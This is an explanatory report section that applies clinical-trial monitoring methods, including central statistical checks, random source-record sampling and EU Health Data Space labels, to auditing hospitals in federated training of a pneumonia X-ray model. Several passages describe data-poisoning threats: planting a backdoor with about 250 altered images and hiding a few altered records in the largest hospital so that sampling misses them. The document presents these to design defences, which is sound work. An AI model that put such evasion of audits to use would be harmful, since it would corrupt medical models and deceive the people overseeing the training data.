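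*Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (2021) is a systematic review published by Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence. It combined the two large studies that compared risk-based monitoring with extensive monitoring. The risk of a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high under risk-based monitoring (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much.

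A sponsor that makes fewer visits has to choose which sites to visit. In the TEMPER study, Stenning and colleagues tested whether centrally available information is a good guide to that choice. The study covered three large British cancer trials whose organisers already used triggers, such as a site returning fewer than 80% of its forms, leaving queries unanswered for months, or worrying the trial team. The researchers matched each of 42 sites with high trigger scores to a low-scoring site of similar size and age, and monitors visited both. The study was not randomised, and the monitors knew which sites had high scores.

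| Share of sites with at least one new major or critical finding | Triggered sites | Matched sites |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 88% | 81% |
| Without findings about renewed consent | 86% | 60% |
| Without any findings about consent | 69% | 45% |

On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the triggers were nearly useless. They did better when the researchers excluded renewed consent, which patients have to give when a trial's information changes and which hospitals often obtain late. Even then, more than half of the sites that looked fine in central checks had a serious fault. Stenning and colleagues concluded that sponsors still need to visit such sites unless the central methods improve.

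### How central statistical monitoring works

Most triggers in TEMPER were simple counts with a threshold. Central statistical monitoring instead compares each site's patient data with the data from all the other sites.

Love and colleagues distinguish central monitoring from ordinary data cleaning. Asking site C why a patient has a temperature of 389 degrees is data cleaning, whereas noticing that the site takes six months to answer such questions is central monitoring, because it concerns how the site works.

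Suppose each hospital in the antibiotic trial reports one systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) for each of its 200 patients, along with any adverse events:

| Hospital | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Readings ending in 0 | Adverse events per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other seven, typically | 130 | 15 | 10% | 0.8 |
| C | 131 | 15 | 35% | 0.7 |
| G | 130 | 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| J | 142 | 15 | 10% | 1.1 |

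Hospital J's average is 12 points above the rest. If all hospitals treated the same kind of patient, the average of 200 readings would vary by only about 1 point between hospitals, and a gap as large as J's would be extremely unlikely. Because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, the usual software estimates how much sites ordinarily differ. If their true averages vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, J is 2.3 standard deviations from the rest, which happens by chance about once in 50 times. The software still flags J, but much less strongly.

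Site G's average is perfect, but the spread of its readings is too small. This can be a sign of fabrication, because people who invent readings tend to stay close to a normal value. A standard deviation of 6 instead of 15 would almost never occur with 200 genuine patients. Where a trial measures the same patient several times, the software can also check whether the repeated readings are suspiciously similar.

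**Digits.** C's staff round to the nearest ten. The last digit should be 0 in about 20 of the 200 readings, and at C it is 0 in 70. The chi-square statistic compares the observed count $O_d$ of each final digit with the expected count $E_d$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}$$

If the other 130 readings at C are spread evenly over the remaining digits, the result is 139. Chance alone would produce a value above 16.9 only 5% of the time.

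Too many missing values suggest carelessness, but too few can also be a bad sign. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an observational study whose organisers regarded fabrication as the greatest risk to their data, treated low numbers of missing values, queries and adverse events as suspicious, since real patients miss appointments and feel ill.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2022), in *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?*, describe a cancer trial in which one site had reported no adverse events in 16 visits, when the average elsewhere implied nearly 13. If events occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none is about three in a million. The staff had not been reporting events as expected. After retraining they began to do so, and some of the events they then reported had happened before anyone raised the alarm.

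*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 papers on these methods. Besides the checks above, it describes tests of whether two measurements are related at one site as they are at others. A patient's height and weight may each be ordinary but odd in combination, and someone who invents them separately may overlook this. Newer methods measure how far a patient's data lie from other patients' data on many variables at once.

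A real trial has hundreds of such tests per site. An honest site with 500 of them would on average fall below the usual 5% threshold in 25, so the software combines the results into a single score. Fronc and colleagues give a simplified version, a weighted geometric mean of the $p$-values:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \log p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the $p$-value of test $j$ at site $i$, the chance of a result at least that unusual if nothing is wrong, and $w_j$ is the test's weight. Closely related tests get less weight so that one oddity does not count several times. With three equally weighted tests, J's $p$-values of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.17. If G had 0.000001, 0.5 and 0.5, it would score 0.006, so one extreme result can outweigh two ordinary ones. The software then works out how often a site would get such a score by chance, and ranks the sites.

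### Whether the flags lead anywhere

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, followed 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. (The match with the number of patients in I-SPY COVID is a coincidence.) In each case the software had flagged the site's overall score and the trial team had investigated. By the time the team closed its investigation, the score had moved closer to normal in 83% of cases.

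Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since an extreme score tends to be less extreme the next time. To estimate how much, de Viron and colleagues ran the software on two finished trials that had not used it. In those trials, 56% of the sites with unusual scores improved without any intervention.

The gap between 83% and 56% is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison group is small, with only 43 flagged sites in two trials. The timing of the last measurement also differs. In the monitored trials, a team normally closes an investigation when the problem seems to have gone, while in the other two, the score was taken at the end of the trial, whatever it was then. Four of the five researchers work for the company that sells the software, and the fifth holds stock in it.

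The score also measures how unusual a site is, not how bad its data are. At one site in a trial of a stomach or bowel treatment, the software raised 19 alarms. The team dismissed 15 immediately because the site had unusually unhealthy patients and its country had different rules about some assessments. The other four led the team to missing data and unreported adverse events. The site resembled both J and C, and people who knew the trial had to separate the harmless alarms from those that revealed problems.

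*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether statistical checks could identify sites with problems. A senior monitor visited 12 sites that the checks had flagged and nine that had low scores but that local teams had nominated as possible problems. The monitor found faults at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and at two of the other nine. The checks identified sites with faults better than the local teams did, though most of the faults were minor.

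### Tests with planted fraud

Any method is hard to judge on real trials because nobody knows which sites are honest. Some researchers have therefore planted false data and tried to find it. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 reports on ways of identifying risky sites, including two tests in which doctors helped to make up the data.

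Knepper and colleagues tested fraud detection in four scenarios. The best results on each measure were six of seven fraudulent sites detected, 23 of 171 honest sites wrongly flagged, and three of 11 flags correct. These results do not all come from the same scenario, so a sponsor should expect worse. A smaller test by O'Kelly detected one of three fraudulent sites and wrongly flagged one of 19 honest ones.

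False alarms matter more when fraud is rare. Suppose a method detects 86% of fraudulent sites and wrongly flags 13% of honest ones, which are roughly Knepper's best figures. In a trial with 100 sites, one of them fraudulent, it would flag about 14 sites, 13 of them honest. A sponsor could afford to visit those 14 sites instead of all 100, but a flag alone would not justify accusing a site of fraud.

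Small frauds are harder to detect. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* describes programs that detected invented patients whose values were too close to the average of all patients. The programs missed other invented patients, in some cases because a centre had too few of them.

Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet been shown to sort sites reliably enough for wider use. They added that monitoring visits are an imperfect standard for judging these methods, since a monitor who spends a few days at one hospital may miss what a comparison across all of them would reveal.

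### Fraud and consent

The objection that fewer site visits will let fraud and consent failures go undetected is stronger for consent than for fraud.

Monitors who visit trial sites most often find problems with consent. Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, counted 2,961 findings from 214 visits in Basel. About 49% concerned patients' rights, typically a consent form with a wrong signature or date, and three findings led to a change in a value relevant to a study's main results. Statistical checks on data such as blood pressure cannot detect an unsigned consent form. The monitors also worried that they would miss systematic errors because they made so few visits.

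A sponsor can make fewer site visits and still check every patient's consent. ADAMON's lighter monitoring did so, and auditors found consent breaches for 14% of patients under it, against 16% under extensive monitoring. Of the 292 consent findings, 180 concerned the date beside the signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had entered a trial without knowing it. Stenning and colleagues suggest that trial offices could read consent forms centrally, with names hidden, ideally before treatment begins. That would catch a missing signature sooner than a site visit months later would, but it would not show whether the doctor had explained the trial.

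The traditional visit is worse at catching fraud than its reputation suggests. If G's staff wrote the same invented number on both the forms and the charts, a monitor who compares them will find that they agree. Checking that each patient exists does expose wholly invented patients, and monitors did that in both arms of ADAMON. But its auditors counted breaches of the rules and did not measure how much fraud either regime caught, so the study can't show that lighter monitoring is safe against fraud.

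How much this matters depends on how common fraud is, and estimates vary widely. Cragg and colleagues think extensive fabrication is rare enough for individual cases to become notorious. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a 2021 audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and judged that 44% contained false data. Those trials were all submitted to one journal, and trials overseen by a regulator may be better. According to the same paper, invented data can be statistically plausible and raise no flags.

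Site visits and statistical checks therefore work better together than either does alone. The narrow spread of G's readings would not prove misconduct, but it would give the monitor a reason to look beyond the charts that G's staff filled in and ask for records they did not write, such as the readings stored in the blood pressure machine.

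## Applying trial monitoring to federated training

The company behind the pneumonia model could hire a monitor, as the sponsor of a drug trial does. But trial monitoring relies on conditions that a federation only partly meets:

| | Antibiotic trial | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the hospital | Reported values for each patient | Updates, counts and statistics |
| Permission to read the records | Each patient signs it | Usually none, since the images come from ordinary care |
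| Staff | Trained on the protocol before the first patient | Radiologists who wrote their reports to treat patients, often years earlier |
| Critical data | A few endpoints defined in advance | One label per image, and the image itself |
| Amount | 2,000 patients | 100,000 images |
| Inspectors | Medicines regulators | Authorities and notified bodies, from August 2028 if the law stays as it is |
| Removing a bad hospital | Repeat the analysis | Repeat the training |

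### Which parts of the analogy hold

In a trial, the original records stay at the hospital, but the sponsor receives the data. It has G's 200 blood pressure readings and can see that their spread is too narrow. In federated training, the company has none of G's labels, so it cannot analyse them. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) describes centralised monitoring as an evaluation of "accumulated data", and in a federation no such data accumulate at the centre.

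Programs that run the same tests at each hospital are limited to tests that somebody thought of beforehand. A statistician who holds the data can follow up an odd result with ten more questions the same afternoon, but the company would have to send ten more programs to ten hospitals.

Source data verification transfers better to federated training, because it compares two records of the same fact and the hospital holds both. The archive has the original X-ray and the radiologist's report, and the training set has a copy of the image with a label. A monitor who opens both can see whether G changed anything between the archive and the training set. For C, the monitor also needs a second radiologist, because C's archive contains the same wrong diagnoses as its training set.

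Permission is harder to get, because trial patients agree in writing that monitors may read their files, and most of the patients in the ten hospitals' archives never did. Annex 2 of the guideline, which takes effect on 15 January 2027, covers the similar case of trials that reuse records from ordinary care, held by hospitals, insurers or registries. Under the annex, the sponsor should sign agreements that let it check the source records and let regulators inspect them. Patients can consent to this, or in some regions an ethics committee can give permission instead. If the owner of the data will not allow access, the sponsor should consult the regulator.

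Annex 2 also ties the depth of checking to the importance of the data. For exploratory results, a sponsor may only need to assess the systems and processes that produced the records, but for the main results it may have to confirm individual events in the original records. The company's labels belong with the main results, because the model learns from them what pneumonia looks like. The guideline covers trials of medicines and does not bind the company, but the company can follow it as a recognised standard.

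Experience from trials is a poor guide to how many errors federated training can tolerate. A trial's result is an average, so scattered errors usually have little effect on it, and the corrections in the I-SPY COVID trial changed no conclusion. Scattered wrong labels affect a model in much the same way, but an attacker might need to alter only 250 images to plant a backdoor.

The ten training sets can be complete before the first round, so the monitor can check them all before training starts. A trial monitor can't do this because trial data arrive over months or years. An early check is also more useful to the company than to a trial sponsor. A sponsor that finds bad data late can drop the hospital and rerun its analysis, but the company would have to retrain the model on the other nine sets.

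### What a sample can show

A radiologist who spent one minute on each of the 100,000 images would need about 1,700 hours, so the monitor has to work with samples. If a share $p$ of a hospital's records is bad and the monitor draws $m$ records at random, the chance that the sample contains no bad record is about

$$(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $m = 300$, this is 4.9%. So if a radiologist checks 300 of A's images and finds no wrong label, the company can say with 95% confidence that A's error rate is below about 1%. The same result at G would support the same statement about G's error rate, although A has eight times as many images, because only the sample size matters when the sample is a small part of the whole.

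| Fault | Bad records | Sample | Chance of drawing none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's careless labels | 400 of 8,000 | 100 | 0.6% |
| A backdoor planted at G | 250 of 5,000 | 100 | 0.6% |
| A backdoor planted by someone at A | 250 of 40,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Fifty records altered by someone at A | 50 of 40,000 | 300 | 69% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to find carelessness, which produces many errors that any competent reader can see. It is much worse for finding sabotage, because a saboteur can alter very few records and hide them in the largest hospital. The monitor would have to read about 2,300 images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the fifty altered images. Even then, one odd record among 2,300 would look like an ordinary mistake.

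A sample can reveal clumsier sabotage. If G had relabelled 500 sick patients as healthy, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong labels, all in the same direction. A sample of the same size at C would contain about 15, of which roughly 12 would be healthy patients labelled as sick and three would be sick patients labelled as healthy. From those 15 errors, the company could estimate C's error rate at between 3% and 8%.

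J probably gains most from sampling, because a clean sample of 300 would be direct evidence that its labels are right. The second reader should have experience with older scanners, or J's poor images will cause disputes unrelated to how carefully J labelled them.

Second readers also make mistakes. If a reader notices only 80% of wrong labels, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.2% instead of 1%. If the reader wrongly disputes 2% of correct labels, a hospital with no errors will appear to have about six in a sample of that size. Two readers who work separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce both problems.

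### A plan for the ten hospitals

The monitoring could run as follows:

1. Before the first round, every hospital signs the same contract. It sets the labelling protocol, obliges the hospital to keep the original X-rays and reports, gives a monitor and the authorities access to them, and states when the company may exclude a hospital.
2. Each hospital commits to its training set by sending the company a hash.
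3. The monitor then draws 300 records at random. The order matters, because if G knew the sample before it committed, it could restore those 300 records and leave the rest altered.
4. The monitor opens the records at the hospital or in a secure remote session. The monitor compares each training image with the archived X-ray and each label with the original report, and two radiologists read the image without seeing the label.
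5. The monitor also draws 100 chest X-rays from the archive and looks for each one in the training set or on the list of exclusions. If a hospital had silently dropped a tenth of its scans, about ten would be missing.
6. During training, each hospital returns monthly statistics, such as the share of pneumonia labels for each scanner. The monitor compares them with the other hospitals' figures and with the hospital's own past.
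7. The company follows up what the monitor finds.

Step 4 separates faults that look alike from outside. An image that differs from the archived X-ray points to tampering or a fault in the cleaning program. A label that differs from the report points to a copying error. If both match but the two radiologists disagree with the label, the original diagnosis was probably wrong. For ten hospitals, the reading would take about 100 hours at a minute per image, plus time to settle disputes.

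The company can borrow its follow-up rules from clinical trials. Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, a sponsor that finds serious failings should look for the cause, correct it and confirm that the correction worked. If significant failings persist, the sponsor should consider ending the site's participation and tell the regulator promptly. The guideline also allows monitors to enlarge a sample when earlier results were poor.

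C would relabel its images, commit to the new version and have a second sample checked before training starts. G would have to explain why all its errors recorded sick patients as healthy, and the company would probably exclude it. J would stay, with the monitor's report on file in case someone later asks why. The rule is hardest to apply to A, the largest hospital, so the company should agree on the threshold for exclusion before anyone knows whose records are bad.

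The plan leaves two gaps. The monitor does not check that a hospital trained on the records it committed to, so the company still needs a proof of training. A hospital that falsified both its archive and its training set would pass every comparison except the second reading.

### What real federations already do

CVDLINK's *Building trustworthy AI for cardiovascular health* (2026) describes an EU-funded federation whose institutions have signed a joint controller agreement under the GDPR. The agreement sets out which data they may use, how they must protect that data, what happens after an incident and how a partner can leave. The project also has a data management plan, and ethics committees review its prospective studies. These measures mainly protect patients and divide responsibility. The account does not mention anyone from outside the federation comparing training records with the originals.

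Automatic checks also run at the hospitals in the cardiology project DataTools4Heart, which was evaluating several ways of handling missing data, according to ICT&health. The brain tumour federation came closer to source data verification when it examined a few cases that Site 48 had shared, but it did so because the site's scores were low.

None of the federations described so far reports that an independent monitor read a random sample of records at every hospital. Nor does any report commitments made before such a check, which remain a research proposal. A trial sponsor would recognise these federations' paperwork, but would also expect monitors to visit the hospitals.

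Many health data holders would also start with limited data quality assurance. *Data protection, interoperability and governance assessment tool* found in a proof-of-concept survey of health data centres that only a third of the sample used standards and protocols for it.

### Who could be the monitor

The hospitals' own auditors are the cheapest choice, and they already have access to the records, so no outsider has to see a patient's file. The trial guideline requires only that monitors take no part in running the trial at the site they check, and a hospital's audit department could meet that condition. However, its staff still work for the hospital. C's auditors could find its errors, since C wants to know about them, but the company could hardly rely on G's auditors to expose G. The hospitals could send auditors to one another, but this would need a legal basis for showing them patients'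 records, and ten hospitals that want the project to succeed may not check one another thoroughly.

A notified body has the independence and the legal right to see the data, but it assesses the finished system before sale, when correcting C's labels requires retraining. Because it must stay independent of the companies it assesses, it could not run a company's monitoring and then judge the result. It could check the monitor's work by drawing its own small sample.

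A firm that already monitors clinical trials is the most likely candidate to monitor federated training. Its staff know how to find a value in a hospital's records and write up a discrepancy, and it could hire radiologists for the second readings. The company would pay the firm, as sponsors do in trials, which gives the firm a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The contract could reduce this problem by requiring the firm to send every report to the hospitals, the notified body and the company at the same time.

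### The European Health Data Space

Public authorities may take over some of this work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) set up the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records for treatment and reusing them in research. Each member state must designate at least one health data access body to decide who may reuse data. The permitted purposes include scientific research that involves training and testing algorithms, expressly among them those in medical devices and AI systems.

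The regulation also creates a data quality and utility label. It covers, where applicable:

- documentation, including the source of the data;
- technical quality, such as completeness, accuracy and consistency;
- the hospital's procedures for managing quality, including audits and bias examination;
- the period and population that the data cover;
- the time it takes to provide the data;
- changes to the dataset, such as merging or adding data.

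This list is close to what Article 10 of the AI Act requires, and the Commission must take that article into account when writing the label's specifications. A labelled dataset could therefore become convenient evidence for a provider.

The label is weaker than it sounds because the data holder applies it. C and G would both describe the labels in their data as accurate, though only C would believe it. The label is mandatory only for datasets collected and processed with public funding, and Article 78 does not make clear whether a public hospital's ordinary archive counts. The label is for datasets that holders make available through access bodies, so ten hospitals that join a private federation by contract might never need one.

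Access bodies supervise the labels. A hospital must give the body enough documentation to verify its label, and the body can demand any information it needs to check compliance. A hospital that fails to provide the documentation can be fined up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, although member states may limit fines on public bodies. Routine verification relies on documents, and a closer look needs a reason. If the body has reason to think a label is inaccurate, it must assess the dataset and revoke the label if the data fall short. The monitor could provide such a reason, for instance by reporting 15 wrong labels in a sample of 300.

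QUANTUM, an EU-funded project with 36 partners, is designing the label, but how it will work in practice is still undecided. CESSDA's *New Report from QUANTUM Reveals Fragmented Data Quality Landscape* (2026) reports that the project reviewed 66 open-source quality tools and surveyed 27 institutions in 13 countries. *Deliverable 3.1. Assessment report on the implementation process* (Belien, Boiten and colleagues) covers a pilot in which data holders tried the labelling tool between April and December 2025. According to a project document published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the label must cover imaging data and be simple enough for holders with limited infrastructure. A label that every small hospital can complete is unlikely to require second readings by radiologists. QUANTUM (2026) lists unresolved questions, including how compulsory the system should be and what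 resources validation would need.

The dates are also a problem for the company. The Commission must set the label's specifications by 26 March 2027, and the rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, almost eight months after the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices. According to ICT&health's *EHDS*, the Commission had published three detailed acts by mid-October 2026, on exchanging data, identifying patients and staff, and describing datasets, but none on the label. Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026) lists the rules for the cross-border network as a draft open for comment in September.

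From 2029, though, the company could avoid part of its problem by applying for a permit through the system. The access body would then collect the hospitals' images and open them to the company in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system from which users can take only non-personal data. The company's staff could look at the X-rays, with codes replacing patients' identities if anonymised images were not sufficient. They could also search for duplicates and compare hospitals, which federated training prevents. If the hospitals were in several countries, the Commission could host the environment if the national contact points requested it.

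This would take at least eight months if every party used its ordinary time limit, and at least 14 with extensions. The company would also see only what the hospitals delivered, so G could alter its images before delivering them.

A hospital could instead keep its data and offer its own secure environment, if its country lets hospitals apply to become "trusted health data holders" and the access body finds that it qualifies. This is the closest the regulation comes to federated training, but the access body has to review what users download. Training for 60 rounds at ten hospitals would produce 600 updates, each of which might contain personal data. Several experts interviewed for *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* considered federated learning still largely theoretical in this setting. SHAIPED, an EU project that runs until 2028, is working out how access bodies could support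 the development of AI medical devices.

### Why phones are different

None of these arrangements would work for a model trained on a million phones. A phone has no archive of source records, so a monitor would have nothing to compare the training data with. Reading the data would also mean reading private messages. People who agreed to this would probably differ from those who refused, which would bias the random sample.

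Sampling also proves much less when each site is tiny. If a monitor checked 300 phones out of a million and found nothing wrong, the company could say that fewer than about 1% of phones were bad, but that could still be 10,000 phones under one attacker's control. Checking every phone for one minute would take nearly 17,000 hours, and the owner of an excluded phone could register another.

Some drug trials collect data from patients' homes through wearable devices and video calls. Even in these trials, an investigator knows who each participant is, reviews their safety data and is responsible for the records. In federated training, nobody has that role for a phone that joins one round overnight and never returns.
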